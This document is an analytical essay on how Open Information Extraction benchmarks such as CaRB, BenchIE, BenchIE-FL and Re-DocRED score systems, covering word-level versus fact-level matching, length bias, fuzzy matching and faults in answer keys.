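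WiRe57 also lists some facts in two forms. For a sentence about a statistical method, its key has an active triple (earlier authors proposed the method) and a passive one (the method had been proposed by earlier authors). Both describe the same event, but each counts separately towards recall.

### True but uninformative triples

A triple can be true and still carry almost no information. Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011), in *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction*, described the output of the leading systems of the time as "rife with uninformative and incoherent extractions". In an example that Léchelle and colleagues take from them, (Faust; made; a deal) is pointless when the right triple is (Faust; made a deal with; the devil). The shorter triple omits the other party to the deal, which is what a reader would want to know.

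The credit for this triple depends largely on where the key divides the words. Under the key above, the objects "a deal" and "the devil" share no words, so WiRe57's scorer would reject the triple. CaRB would count only "Faust" and "made", giving a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.36. But an annotator might just as reasonably divide the same seven words as (Faust; made; a deal with the devil). All four words of the output would then be in the right slots, and both CaRB and WiRe57's scorer would give it a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.73. OIE2016's word-overlap scorer would accept the output in full under either key, and the head rule would accept it under the second, where "deal" is the head of the object.

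Lamarche and Langlais give a similar example, in which a system extracts (Alex; is now; living) from "Alex lived in Paris and is now living in Cologne". The useful triple is (Alex; is now living in; Cologne). CaRB would give the uninformative triple a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.60. WiRe57's scorer would give it no credit, because "living" and "Cologne" don't match. Requiring a shared word in the object is a simple and fairly effective test for uninformative triples, but a triple can pass even if the only shared word is "the".

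### Length bias

Counting recall in words favours long triples over short ones, even when the short ones contain more of the key's facts. WiRe57's annotation guidelines include a good example. From "Solo Piano is a great album of classical piano compositions", annotators should write three triples. The article "an" doesn't occur in the sentence, so they mark it as inferred and the scorer leaves it out of recall. The remaining words are:

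- (Solo Piano; is; great): 4 words
- (Solo Piano; is; album): 4 words
- (Solo Piano; is; album of classical piano compositions): 8 words

Suppose one system returns only the long triple and another returns only the two short ones. Every triple matches the key perfectly, so precision is 1.00 for both systems. Their recall depends on the method of counting:

| Output | Key triples found | WiRe57 recall | CaRB recall |
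|---|---|---|---|
| the long triple | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.92 |
| the two short triples | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.83 |

WiRe57 scores the systems equally because the long triple has as many words as the two short ones together. CaRB gives each key triple equal weight, but it also gives the long triple credit for the other two, so the system with fewer triples scores higher. Arguably, the long triple conveys two of the three facts, since an album of piano compositions is obviously an album. In that case the systems should score equally, but CaRB would still favour the system with the long triple.

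Annotation rules can make this worse. CaRB's guidelines favour full arguments, whereas Stanovsky and Dagan wanted the shortest triple that preserves the meaning. Pei and colleagues observe that the principles of OIE are vague enough for benchmark builders to interpret them differently. A system designed to give short answers may lose recall on CaRB simply because it follows a different convention. Stanovsky and colleagues found that the two systems with the best F1 on OIE2016 also had the shortest arguments, averaging 4.6 and 4.7 words against 5.4 in the key. Their evaluation used the head rule, which does not penalise missing modifiers, whereas a word-level scorer would lower recall for each one.

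Precision is supposed to provide the counterweight, since extra words can lower it. But a system that cares only about F1 should still add words that are probably wrong. For a single pair of triples with m shared words and lengths n₁ and n₂, F1 is again 2m / (n₁ + n₂). Suppose the system is considering another word, which has a probability q of matching a word in the key that it hasn't yet recovered. Adding the word raises the expected F1 if

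- 2(m + q) / (n₁ + n₂ + 1) > 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

which simplifies to q > F1/2. If the triple's F1 is currently 0.50, any word with more than a one-in-four chance of being in the key is worth adding.

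## What changes when whole facts are matched instead of words?

Adding a doubtful word to a triple can raise a system's score only if the scorer counts words. BenchIE, a benchmark by Gashteovski and colleagues, matches whole facts instead. Its key lists every wording of a fact that the annotators would accept, and an output triple is correct only if it matches one of them exactly. Exact matching was too strict for earlier OIE keys because they usually held one wording per fact, but a long enough list mostly solves that problem.

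### Fact synsets

A fact synset is the set of all acceptable wordings of one fact. For the sentence about Senator Mitchell's votes, one of BenchIE's synsets has two lines with the same subjects and relation. The object of the shorter line is just "sufficient votes". The longer line is:

- (he | Sen. Mitchell; is confident he has; sufficient votes to block [such] [a] measure)

The upright bar separates alternatives, and square brackets mark words that a system may leave out. The longer line has two subjects and two optional words, so it stands for eight triples (2 × 2 × 2). With s possible subjects and j optional words, a line expands to s × 2ʲ triples. In AnnIE, the annotation tool that Friedrich and colleagues built, the annotator marks a word as optional and the program generates the variants. English synsets average 101 triples, while those in the Chinese version of BenchIE average 5.4,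 mainly because Chinese has no articles.

The annotators also listed differences that go beyond optional words:

- **Slot boundaries:** (Michael Jordan; was born in; Brooklyn), (Michael Jordan; was born; in Brooklyn) and (Michael Jordan; was; born in Brooklyn) belong to the same synset.
- **Names:** in "His son, John Crozie, was an aviation pioneer", the subject may be "His son" or "John Crozie".
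- **Voice:** "The ball was kicked by John" also yields (John; kicked; the ball).

BenchIE's guidelines exclude triples containing a word that isn't in the sentence, subjects and objects that join several things with "and", and objects that contain complex clauses. BenchIE covers only facts expressed by verbs, so *Rules still work for Open Information Extraction* (2024), which used it to test Chinese systems, needed a separate dataset for attributes expressed by nouns.

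One annotation guideline lets unsupported claims into the answer key. For the sentence "Conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya", annotators write one synset for what the theorists say and another for (Barack Obama; was born in; Kenya). Exact matching therefore gives full credit to a system that returns only the Kenya triple, even though the sentence attributes that claim to conspiracy theorists.

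Two expert annotators worked through 300 randomly chosen CaRB sentences in three rounds:

1. Each of them independently wrote down every acceptable triple and grouped the triples into synsets.
2. They went through CaRB's key and added any correct triples that they had missed.
3. They did the same with the output of the systems they were about to test.

The annotators then merged their lists and settled disagreements by discussion. The second and third rounds added very few triples, which suggests the lists were already nearly complete for the systems tested. The lists have not been checked in this way for later systems, which are penalized for any good wording the annotators did not foresee.

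The English key has 1,350 synsets and 136,357 triples, or about 455 triples per sentence. CaRB has 783 triples for the same 300 sentences, fewer than three each. Each annotator spent 80 hours on the English key, or 16 minutes per sentence. Gashteovski and colleagues measured agreement as the share of one annotator's synsets that the other's triples covered, averaged over both directions, and got 0.79. Most disagreements were about which words are optional, so the annotators agreed more on the facts than on the exact wordings a system must match. Lamarche and Langlais later re-annotated the key by hand.

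### Credit once per fact

BenchIE counts three things:

- a true positive is a synset that at least one output triple matches
- a false negative is a synset that no output triple matches
- a false positive is an output triple that matches nothing in any synset

Precision is then TP / (TP + FP), and recall is TP / (TP + FN).

The Mitchell sentence has four synsets. Suppose a system returns three triples with the right subject and relation, and with these objects:

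| Object of the output triple | Result on BenchIE |
|---|---|
| sufficient votes | matches the synset about the votes |
| sufficient votes to block such a measure | matches the same synset |
| sufficient procedural actions | false positive |

The system has one true positive, one false positive and three false negatives, so its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.25 and its F1 0.33. The false triple outscored the short true one on CaRB, but when whole facts are matched it only lowers precision, and the second wording of the true fact gets no credit.

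A system isn't penalized for returning a second accepted wording of the same fact, so it can raise its score somewhat by guessing several wordings. Suppose each wording it tries has an even chance of being on the list of accepted wordings, independently of the others. If the system returns one wording per fact, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. If it returns two, it covers 75% of the facts and produces an average of one false positive per fact. Precision falls to 0.43, but F1 rises to 0.55. A third wording would lower F1 to 0.52.

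Real wordings of a fact are not independent tries at a match, but at least one system may benefit from producing many of them. Fatahi Bayat, Bhutani and Jagadish (2022) report in *CompactIE* that MinIE tries to word each fact in many different ways. On BenchIE, it returned 1.36 times as many triples as their own system, which aims for one wording per fact. They credit this for MinIE's much higher recall.

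### The same systems on both benchmarks

Gashteovski and colleagues tested six extractors on CaRB and BenchIE. They first removed triples with inferred words, which BenchIE doesn't cover, from both the systems' output and CaRB's key. They also wrote a naive extractor as a baseline. For every verb in the sentence, it returns a triple with everything before the verb as the subject, the verb as the relation and everything after it as the object.

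| System | Kind | Precision, CaRB | Precision, BenchIE | Recall, CaRB | Recall, BenchIE | F1, CaRB | F1, BenchIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2OIE | neural | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| ClausIE | rules | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| OpenIE6 | neural | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ROIE | neural | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| MinIE | rules | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
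| Naive extractor | baseline | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Stanford OIE | rules | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

CaRB scores systems higher than BenchIE does, on average by 14 percentage points for precision, 38 for recall and 26 for F1. These averages include the naive extractor. Without it, the average gaps for the six real systems are about 13, 33 and 25 points.

The naive extractor had a recall of 0.70 on CaRB, higher than any real system, and 0.02 on BenchIE. The Mitchell sentence shows how this can happen. If the extractor treats "is", "has" and "block" as verbs, it returns:

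- (Sen. Mitchell; is; confident he has sufficient votes … procedural actions)
- (Sen. Mitchell is confident he; has; sufficient votes … procedural actions)
- (Sen. Mitchell … votes to; block; such a measure … procedural actions)

The extractor works much like Munchkin, except that it splits a sentence only at verbs. Its triples with "is" and "has" each put 13 of the 16 words in the same slot as CaRB's key triple does, so CaRB's recall for the sentence is 0.81. Precision is only 0.27, because CaRB pairs only one of the three outputs with its single key triple. None of the outputs is on BenchIE's list, so the extractor scores zero there. CaRB's precision rule lowers the extractor's F1 to 0.36, which is still well above Stanford OIE's.

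Long triples help real systems in the same way. ROIE's triples average 16 tokens, compared with 7.7 for Stanford OIE's. ROIE had about twice Stanford OIE's recall on CaRB but found barely half as many facts on BenchIE.

### A different ranking

M2OIE has the highest F1 on CaRB, 17 points above MinIE, but on BenchIE it scores 11 points below MinIE, which ties with ClausIE for first place. The other two neural systems also score above MinIE on CaRB and below it on BenchIE. Not every rule-based system beats the neural ones on BenchIE, however. Stanford OIE uses rules, as MinIE does, but scores no higher than ROIE, a neural system.

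Gashteovski and colleagues conclude that neural extractors overfit to CaRB because their developers trained and tuned them on triples that resemble CaRB's. That is plausible, but BenchIE's own guidelines favour short arguments and separate facts. MinIE was designed to produce both, and Gashteovski was one of its developers.

These preferences matter because BenchIE rejects some true triples. In one of its sentences, a large gravestone was erected in 1866, over 100 years after a man's death. BenchIE accepts the triple (A large gravestone; was erected; in 1866) but counts it as a false positive if the object also includes "over 100 years after his death". CaRB's own key triple about Mitchell's votes, which repeats the sentence word for word, is also missing from the four synsets that Gashteovski and colleagues print for that sentence. Some of the gap between the benchmarks therefore comes from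 true triples that are longer than BenchIE allows.

Human judgments indicate how large this effect is. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two graduate students judge six systems' triples for 100 CaRB sentences, without knowing which system had produced them. The students marked whether each triple was correct and whether it was compact, meaning that no slot was longer than ten words, contained a conjunction or could be a triple of its own. The table compares their verdicts with the systems' BenchIE scores. All figures are percentages except the counts.

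| System | Correct | Correct and compact | Number of correct triples | BenchIE precision | BenchIE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMoJIE | 90 | 48 | 156 | 34.3 | 12.8 |
| M2OIE | 79 | 47 | 151 | 39.2 | 16.1 |
| OpenIE6 | 78 | 51 | 210 | 31.1 | 21.4 |
| CompactIE | 76 | 72 | 175 | 40.3 | 19.0 |
| MinIE | 58 | 46 | 217 | 42.9 | 27.8 |
| NestIE | 49 | 49 | 84 | 37.1 | 10.2 |

IMoJIE's triples were correct far more often than MinIE's, but IMoJIE has lower precision on BenchIE. When triples must be compact as well as correct, the two systems are nearly equal. A BenchIE precision of 34% doesn't mean that two thirds of a system's triples are false.

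BenchIE's recall agrees much better with the students. It ranks the systems in the same order as their numbers of correct triples, except that it swaps IMoJIE and M2OIE, which were only five triples apart. The two tests used different sentences, and MinIE's count probably includes several wordings of the same fact. Still, BenchIE seems to be a better guide to how much a system finds than to how often it is wrong.

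BenchIE, unlike CaRB, requires systems to split joined phrases, which Kolluru and colleagues' annotators also favored. From a sentence about Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen, a system must return one triple for each player. On sentences with joined phrases, M2OIE's F1 drops from 0.34 to 0.16, while the F1 of OpenIE6, which splits them, drops only from 0.29 to 0.23.

### Three variants for different uses

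A program that fills a knowledge base needs clean names in the subject and object slots. A summariser may simply join the slots into a sentence, in which case the boundaries don't matter. Gashteovski and colleagues therefore made three variants of the English key:

| Variant | What it accepts | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| BenchIE-E (entities) | only triples whose subject and object are whole concepts, such as (Michael Jordan; was born in; Brooklyn) | MinIE |
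| BenchIE-C (concatenation) | any division of the words, as long as the joined text is right | ClausIE |
| BenchIE-M (minimality) | only triples without optional words, such as (Albert Einstein; was; scientist) instead of "a smart scientist" | MinIE |

Every system scores higher on BenchIE-C than on the standard version. For MinIE and Stanford OIE the difference is very small, so when they choose the right words, they usually put them in the right slots. ClausIE and the neural systems score much lower on BenchIE-E. ClausIE is therefore a good choice for summaries but a poor one for knowledge bases, although it ties with MinIE on the standard version.

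The gap between the neural and rule-based systems is much smaller on BenchIE-C than on BenchIE-E, so part of the neural systems' low score must come from where they divide the words. They do worst on BenchIE-M because they are not built to drop unnecessary words. But this variant is hard for every system, and even MinIE loses half its score.

Gashteovski and colleagues also found that ClausIE and MinIE get almost the same precision on CaRB as on BenchIE-C, and they take this as a sign that CaRB effectively ignores slot boundaries. Similar scores for two systems are weak evidence for that, since CaRB compares triples slot by slot and gives no credit for a word in the wrong slot.

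### Scores in 2026

In September 2026 Fedorov and Malykh reported that their neural system DiffIE had the highest average F1 on BenchIE. They also used a stricter version of CaRB, in which each output triple can match only one key triple for recall as well as for precision.

| System | Kind | CaRB F1 | CaRB F1, one-to-one | BenchIE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClausIE (2013) | rules | 45.0 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
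| IMoJIE (2020) | neural | 53.5 | 41.4 | 18.6 |
| OpenIE6 (2020) | neural | 52.7 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| DiffIE (2026) | neural | 52.2 | 51.9 | 34.3 |

(ClausIE's CaRB score is the one from CaRB's own paper, before Gashteovski and colleagues removed the triples with inferred words.)

Under the one-to-one rule, IMoJIE loses 12 points and OpenIE6 loses six, all of which they had gained on CaRB by using the same output more than once. DiffIE loses almost nothing and also scores far higher than both on BenchIE, so neural systems have made real progress.

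DiffIE leads ClausIE by 0.3 points. Its score is an average over ten training runs, nine of which beat 34.0, and Fedorov and Malykh report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). But their figure for ClausIE comes from Gashteovski and colleagues, who rounded it to 0.34. The exact score could be anywhere from 33.5 to 34.5, so rounding alone could account for the lead. The results are best read as a tie between DiffIE, a neural system, and ClausIE, a set of rules from 2013. DiffIE has lower precision (38% against 50%) but higher recall (31% against 26%). MinIE, which Fedorov and Malykh leave out of their comparison, is close behind with an F1 of 33.7.

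DiffIE normally returns up to four triples per sentence. Raising that limit to ten lowers its F1 on BenchIE from 34.3 to 27.1, but its F1 on CaRB's development set stays at about 52. This is probably because BenchIE counts every triple the system returns, while CaRB reports the best point on the precision-recall curve, where the scorer has already discarded the least confident triples.

Raising DiffIE's threshold for merging similar triples from 0.9 to 0.95 would increase its BenchIE score to 36.3 and lower its score on CaRB's development set by 2.5 points. Fedorov and Malykh chose 0.9 because they tuned the system on CaRB, and BenchIE has no development set. Their BenchIE result is therefore probably a little lower than the system could achieve, and it depends on a choice they made with the more lenient scorer.

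Most results for general-purpose language models are on CaRB. Fedorov and Malykh list an F1 of 53.4 for ChatGPT, and measured 49.5 on the development set for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Misra, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a BenchIE result in *KGCQual*. They ran three language models on BenchIE's 300 sentences but scored them with their own metric, which measures how well the output preserves the sentence's noun phrases and verbs (0 is a perfect score).

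| Output | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| BenchIE's answer key | 0.142 |
| ClausIE | 0.240 |
| GPT-4.0-mini | 0.276 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.300 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.326 |
| MinIE | 0.657 |

ClausIE beats all three models here, but that is weak evidence of how they would do under BenchIE's own rules. MinIE comes last by a wide margin here, although it is level with ClausIE on BenchIE. Misra and colleagues' formula also doesn't account for which nouns a verb connects, so a triple with its subject and object swapped could score as well as the correct one. The three models are old by late-2026 standards.

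Exact matching would create a different problem for language models, which often rephrase the source text. In one BenchIE sentence, Lugo and Lozano continue to reside in Venezuela. If a model returned (Lugo; lives in; Venezuela), the fact would be correct, but BenchIE would count it as a false positive because "lives" isn't in the sentence.

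## What if the answer key itself is false, irrelevant or incomplete?

BenchIE would count (Lugo; lives in; Venezuela) as an error because its scorer treats the key as correct and complete. Gashteovski and colleagues assume that the key contains every fact expressed by a verb, in every acceptable wording, and nothing that the sentence doesn't state. Where that assumption fails, the scorer counts a fault in the key as the system's error.

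Suppose a sentence states four facts. One system returns exactly those four. Another makes a single mistake, and the key happens to contain the same mistake. If the scorer counts whole facts, their F1 scores are:

| Fault in the key | System with no mistakes | System that shares the fault |
|---|---|---|
| lacks one of the four facts | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| has an extra, false fact | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| has an extra, irrelevant fact | 0.89 | 1.00 |

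With a correct key, the two scores in each row would be swapped. A false or irrelevant entry in the key lowers the better system's recall, because the scorer counts a correct omission as a miss. A missing entry lowers the better system's precision, because the scorer counts a correct item as an error, and the other system loses no recall for omitting that item.

### An audit of BenchIE's key

Lamarche and Langlais looked for such faults in 50 randomly chosen BenchIE sentences. They counted the sentences that had at least one fault of each kind:

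| Fault | Sentences | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 26 (52%) | a system that finds the fact loses precision |
| False fact | 15 (30%) | a false output earns credit |
| Irrelevant fact | 32 (64%) | an uninformative output earns credit |
| Double annotation (one fact in two synsets) | 28 (56%) | one fact counts twice |
| Double meaning (two facts in one synset) | 15 (30%) | a system can omit a fact at no cost |

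The key for the sentence about hydrophobic particles contains the false triple (two hydrophobic particles; come; very close) and omits the sentence's main point, that the basket-like structures around the particles merge when the particles come close. BenchIE therefore gives a system credit for the false claim and penalizes a system that reports the merger.

In the sentence about the homemade bombs, the annotators wrongly marked "of Murray, Utah" as optional, so an output that places the friends' bomb-making only on "the outskirts" gets as much credit as one that names the town.

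Double annotations can even give the vaguer of two answers more credit. For example, one sentence describes a workshop held at Pine Plains, New York. The key has one synset in which "Pine Plains" is optional and another that mentions only New York. A triple that gives the place as "New York" matches both synsets and counts as two true positives, while a triple with the full place name matches only one.

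Scoring can miss omissions when the answer key groups different facts as one. In another sentence, an agency deals with fraud in relation to direct taxes, indirect taxes, tax credits, drug smuggling and money laundering. BenchIE puts all five in one synset, so a system that returns only the triple about drug smuggling gets the same full credit for that synset as a system that returns all five.

These percentages are shares of sentences, which makes the key look worse than shares of synsets would. BenchIE has about 4.5 synsets per sentence, so if each of the 15 affected sentences had one false synset, about 7% of the synsets in the sample would be false. Lamarche and Langlais also judged the key by their own principles, some of which its annotators never meant to follow. For instance, BenchIE excludes facts whose relation isn't in the text, and Lamarche and Langlais say this explains many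 of the missing facts.

The double annotations are harder to dispute because a program can find them. Lamarche and Langlais searched all 300 sentences for identical wordings in different synsets and found them in 135. Most of the cases they checked were real errors. A similar search for double meanings flagged 55 sentences, but they estimate that only about half of those cases were errors.

### Do BenchIE's optional words let false triples through?

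Optional words are a possible source of false entries, since leaving out a word can change a claim. The sentence about Senator Mitchell's votes is a good place to check, because Gashteovski and colleagues print all of its synsets. The line that looks risky is:

- (Sen. Mitchell | he; is; confident [he has sufficient ... actions])

In the printed answer key, the dots stand for words left out to save space, and a system must include or omit the bracketed words as a block. Read literally, the key would allow "confident he has sufficient actions", the claim that BenchIE is supposed to reject. With every bracket treated as a block and duplicates removed, the four synsets expand to 4, 10, 16 and 16 triples. The total of 46 matches the number that Gashteovski and colleagues report, which confirms that the brackets work as blocks. None of the 46 triples contains the claim that Mitchell has actions.

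The answer key accepts (Sen. Mitchell; is; confident), which is true but doesn't say what he is confident about. It is irrelevant by Lamarche and Langlais's standards.

The four synsets also overlap. These two triples have the same words in the same order but belong to different synsets:

- (Sen. Mitchell; is confident he has; sufficient votes to block such a measure)
- (Sen. Mitchell; is confident he has sufficient votes to block; such a measure)

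A system that returns both triples gets credit for two facts, although a reader would learn nothing from the second that isn't in the first. One could defend the double credit on the grounds that the first triple connects Mitchell with the votes and the second connects him with the measure.

### A new key: BenchIE-FL

Lamarche and Langlais then made a new key for the same 300 sentences, called BenchIE-FL. Its main annotation principles are:

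- **Informativity:** a triple must tell the reader something. (He; has written) is too general when the sentence says what he has written.
- **Minimality:** annotators split a triple if its parts are also true separately. "The group was created in 2020 by three people" yields three facts: that the group was created, when, and by whom. "The dog is black and brown" yields only one, because the dog is neither simply black nor simply brown.
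- **Exhaustivity:** the key should cover everything the sentence expresses.
- **Relation completeness:** words that change the meaning of the relation belong in the relation slot. Annotators write (Tokyo's population; is over; 13 millions), not (Tokyo's population; is; over 13 millions).
- **Inference:** the key includes facts that follow directly from the sentence. A mention of "a Jewish Canadian musician" is enough for a triple saying that the musician is Jewish. A statement that he is the son of Ashkenazi Jews is not, because the inference requires outside knowledge.

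Another rule requires annotators to keep the attribution in the relation when a sentence attributes a claim to somebody. From "The earth is flat, according to an Apple Valley man", they may not write (The earth; is; flat). Under this rule, the unattributed triple about Barack Obama's birth in Kenya would no longer earn credit.

BenchIE-FL's answer key has 1,798 facts, about a third more than BenchIE's, and its wordings average 10.6 words, compared with 12.5 in BenchIE. Much of the growth comes from inferred facts. In a sample that Lamarche and Langlais analysed, 34% of BenchIE-FL's facts were inferred, compared with 2.5% of BenchIE's.

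Under the new principles, a system also loses recall if it leaves out obvious facts. For example, from a sentence about a man who has written several newspaper and magazine opinion pieces, annotators record four facts: he has written pieces, opinion pieces, newspaper pieces and magazine pieces. The first follows from any of the others.

### Looser matching rules, tested by hand

BenchIE's exact matching also rejected good outputs. In 26 of the 50 audited sentences, at least one system had returned a valid triple that should have matched the key but didn't. Lamarche and Langlais therefore loosened the matching. Besides ignoring punctuation and capitals, their scorer follows two new rules:

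- **Alternative forms:** if the key has both (Chilly Gonzales; is; Canadian) and (Chilly Gonzales; is a; musician), the scorer can shorten the output (Chilly Gonzales; is a; Canadian musician) to either of them. It gives credit for only one, so the system still loses recall for the other. The scorer splits a phrase only where the key already has both parts, so it won't invent a black dog.
- **Level of detail:** the scorer accepts (Alex; broadcasts; Music on a website), in which Music is the name of a web series. The words are the same as in the key's (Alex; broadcasts Music on; a website), and the subject and relation also occur in (Alex; broadcasts; Music).

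To test the rules, the researchers collected the output of seven systems for the 50 sentences and decided by hand which fact in the key, if any, each triple should match. This produced 9,400 labelled pairs of outputs and key entries.

| Matching rule | F1 against the hand labels |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.83 |
| with alternative forms | 0.87 |
| with level of detail | 0.87 |
| with both | 0.96 |
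| with both, ignoring punctuation and capitals | 0.97 |

If exact matching made no false matches, an F1 of 0.83 means that it missed about 29% of the true matches. The improvement is large, but 0.97 is probably optimistic because Lamarche and Langlais devised the rules after studying these same 50 sentences and don't report a test on others. The set also has only about 300 pairs with a match, and the other 96.8% have none.

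The new, looser rules matter less when the goal is only to rank extractors, because exact matching with a good key does that nearly as well as matching by hand. Lamarche and Langlais compared the ranking under each scorer with the ranking from their hand labels. The correlation was 0.997 for the new rules, 0.961 for exact matching and only 0.219 for WiRe57's word overlap.

The quality of the new key is less certain. Lamarche annotated all 300 sentences alone. Two validators with over 20 years' experience, one of them not an author of the paper, then looked at 25 annotated sentences from each key without knowing which key they came from. They counted the sentences with at least one fault:

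| Fault | BenchIE-FL, co-author | BenchIE-FL, outsider | BenchIE, co-author | BenchIE, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 5 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| Facts that should be split | 3 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Incomplete relations | 4 | 14 | 9 | 18 |

BenchIE-FL did better than BenchIE in five of the six comparisons. The outsider found it worse on minimality, which is an important exception because minimality is one of the repaired key's main principles. The outsider also still found incomplete relations in more than half of the repaired key's sentences.

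Lamarche and Langlais call the validators' agreement moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The validators seem to have agreed less about whole sentences. On minimality in BenchIE-FL, one flagged 3 of the 25 sentences and the other flagged 16, so they disagreed about at least 13. Even with written guidelines, experts evidently differ about what a good key contains.

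### Fuzzy matching as a test of the key

Loosening the matching rule takes much less work than annotating a key again, but an output that the looser rule accepts does not prove that the key was wrong. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) treat every such output as proof in *Beyond Exact Match*, a study of product descriptions. They had two low-cost models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the brand, colour, size and material of 200 products from MAVE, a public benchmark, using four prompts per model. They scored each of the 6,400 answers by exact match and by fuzzy match.

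| Model | F1, exact match | F1, fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 |

Changing the matching rule moved GPT-4o-mini's F1 by 0.121, while changing the model moved F1 by only 0.005 under fuzzy matching. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the evaluation method matters about 23 times as much as the choice of model. The 0.121 difference is a good reason not to compare scores from studies with different matching rules. The ratio is much less useful because it depends on the models compared, and it will be large whenever they perform similarly. Under exact match, these two models differ by 0.017, which would reduce the ratio to about seven.

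Dwivedi and Soni's other main result is that 23.2% of the exact-match failures were "semantically correct", which they call the noise rate of the benchmark's key. Of the 3,172 answers that failed exact match, 737 passed fuzzy match. They count an answer as correct here if it passes fuzzy match, so the 23.2% measures how often the two rules disagree. They say in their introduction that they check answers against the product text, but the calculation uses only the key.

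They also report a kappa of 0.769 between the two rules and take it as a sign that fuzzy matching finds real equivalences. But the kappa follows from the same three numbers (6,400 answers, 3,172 failures and 737 reversals), so it is not additional evidence. They then checked 50 of the 737 reversals by hand and judged all of them correct. This is evidence that many of the reversals are sound, and examples such as "100% cotton" for "Cotton" are convincing. But they call the 50 cases "representative" without saying that they drew them at random. Even in a random sample, 50 correct cases out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

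The fuzzy rule slides the shorter string along the longer one, finds the stretch that fits best, and accepts the answer if at least 80% of the characters agree. A few constructed cases show what it lets through:

| Key | Output | Similarity by their formula | Fuzzy match | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faux leather | leather | 100 | accepts | no |
| gold-plated | gold | 100 | accepts | no |
| 65 inches | 55 inches | 89 | accepts | no |
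| gray | grey | 75 | rejects | yes |

"Leather" gets a perfect score against "faux leather" because the whole output occurs in the key. Any word that changes the meaning of its neighbour causes the same problem. In one of Dwivedi and Soni's examples, the rule accepts "Purple and silver" for "Purple". Whether that answer is right depends on whether the product has silver on it, which can be checked only in the description. They acknowledge that fuzzy matching can accept wrong answers, but still recommend it as the standard method.

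The 23.2% also leaves out values missing from the key, which a noise audit should find. If the key has no value for an attribute and the model returns one, the fuzzy rule always rejects the answer, even if the value is in the product description. Most of what the audit does find is differences in wording, which result as much from the matching rule as from the key.

### Keys that lack most of the facts

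A matching rule can't give credit for a fact that the key doesn't contain in any form. The best-known case of an incomplete key is DocRED, a 2019 dataset for extracting relations from whole Wikipedia articles. An article has about 20 entities, such as people and places, which form nearly 400 ordered pairs. Each pair could have any of the 96 relations on a fixed list, so annotators would have had to consider about 38,000 candidate facts per article.

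DocRED's builders showed annotators a short list of suggested facts for each article. About 20 per article came from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and about eight from a relation-extraction model. The annotators kept an average of 12.5 facts per article. They could also add their own, but *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (2022) found that working from suggestions discouraged them from doing so. Annotating a subset of the articles from scratch showed that the answer key was missing many facts and favoured popular entities and relations.

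In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) corrected DocRED's answer key for 4,053 articles. They used three stronger models to suggest facts. Two people checked each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. The number of facts rose from 50,503 to 120,664. For example, an article about Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble" credits both Max Martin and Shellback as producers, but DocRED had named Martin and not Shellback, so any system that found Shellback lost precision.

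How much precision can a good system lose in this way? If a key contains a share c of the true facts and nothing false, a system that returns all the true facts has a precision of c and a recall of 1, so

- F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

DocRED's development set has 12.3 facts per article, and the revised key, Re-DocRED, has about 35 for the same articles, so c is about 0.35. A system that returned every fact in Re-DocRED would have an F1 of only 0.52 on DocRED. Tan and colleagues report 0.64 for a real system trained on DocRED, which had presumably learned which kinds of facts the annotators tended to record. A system could therefore score higher on DocRED by omitting the kinds of facts the key omits than by finding all the facts.

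To test the effect of missing facts directly, Tan and colleagues also deleted 30% of the facts in Re-TACRED, a cleaner dataset of single sentences. The F1 of the system they tested fell from 0.91 to 0.69, partly because they deleted facts from the training data as well as the test data, which made the system itself worse. When tested only on pairs that were still labelled as related, its F1 fell only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.965. The system could still tell one relation from another, but it could not tell which true facts the key would count.

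Re-DocRED may still contain false facts from DocRED, because Tan and colleagues treated the original entries as correct and didn't recheck them. It is also missing any true fact that was neither in DocRED nor suggested by at least one of their three models.

The choice of key can also reverse a comparison between methods. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, had GPT-5.2 extract facts from 998 DocRED articles by several methods and scored the same outputs with both keys:

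| Method | F1, DocRED | Rank of 8 | F1, Re-DocRED | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (the model criticizes and revises its own answer) | 0.329 | 1 | 0.272 | 5 |
| Reflexion (a similar method) | 0.327 | 2 | 0.277 | 4 |
| One answer without revision | 0.298 | 4 | 0.286 | 3 |
| Revision guided by logical rules | 0.294 | 5 | 0.296 | 1 |

Self-Refine and the rule-guided method swap ranks when Re-DocRED's answer key replaces DocRED's. Self-Refine tends to delete facts from the first answer. Of the deleted facts, 14% were true according to DocRED's key and 31% according to Re-DocRED's. Scoring with the original key therefore gave Self-Refine credit for deleting correct facts that the annotators had missed.

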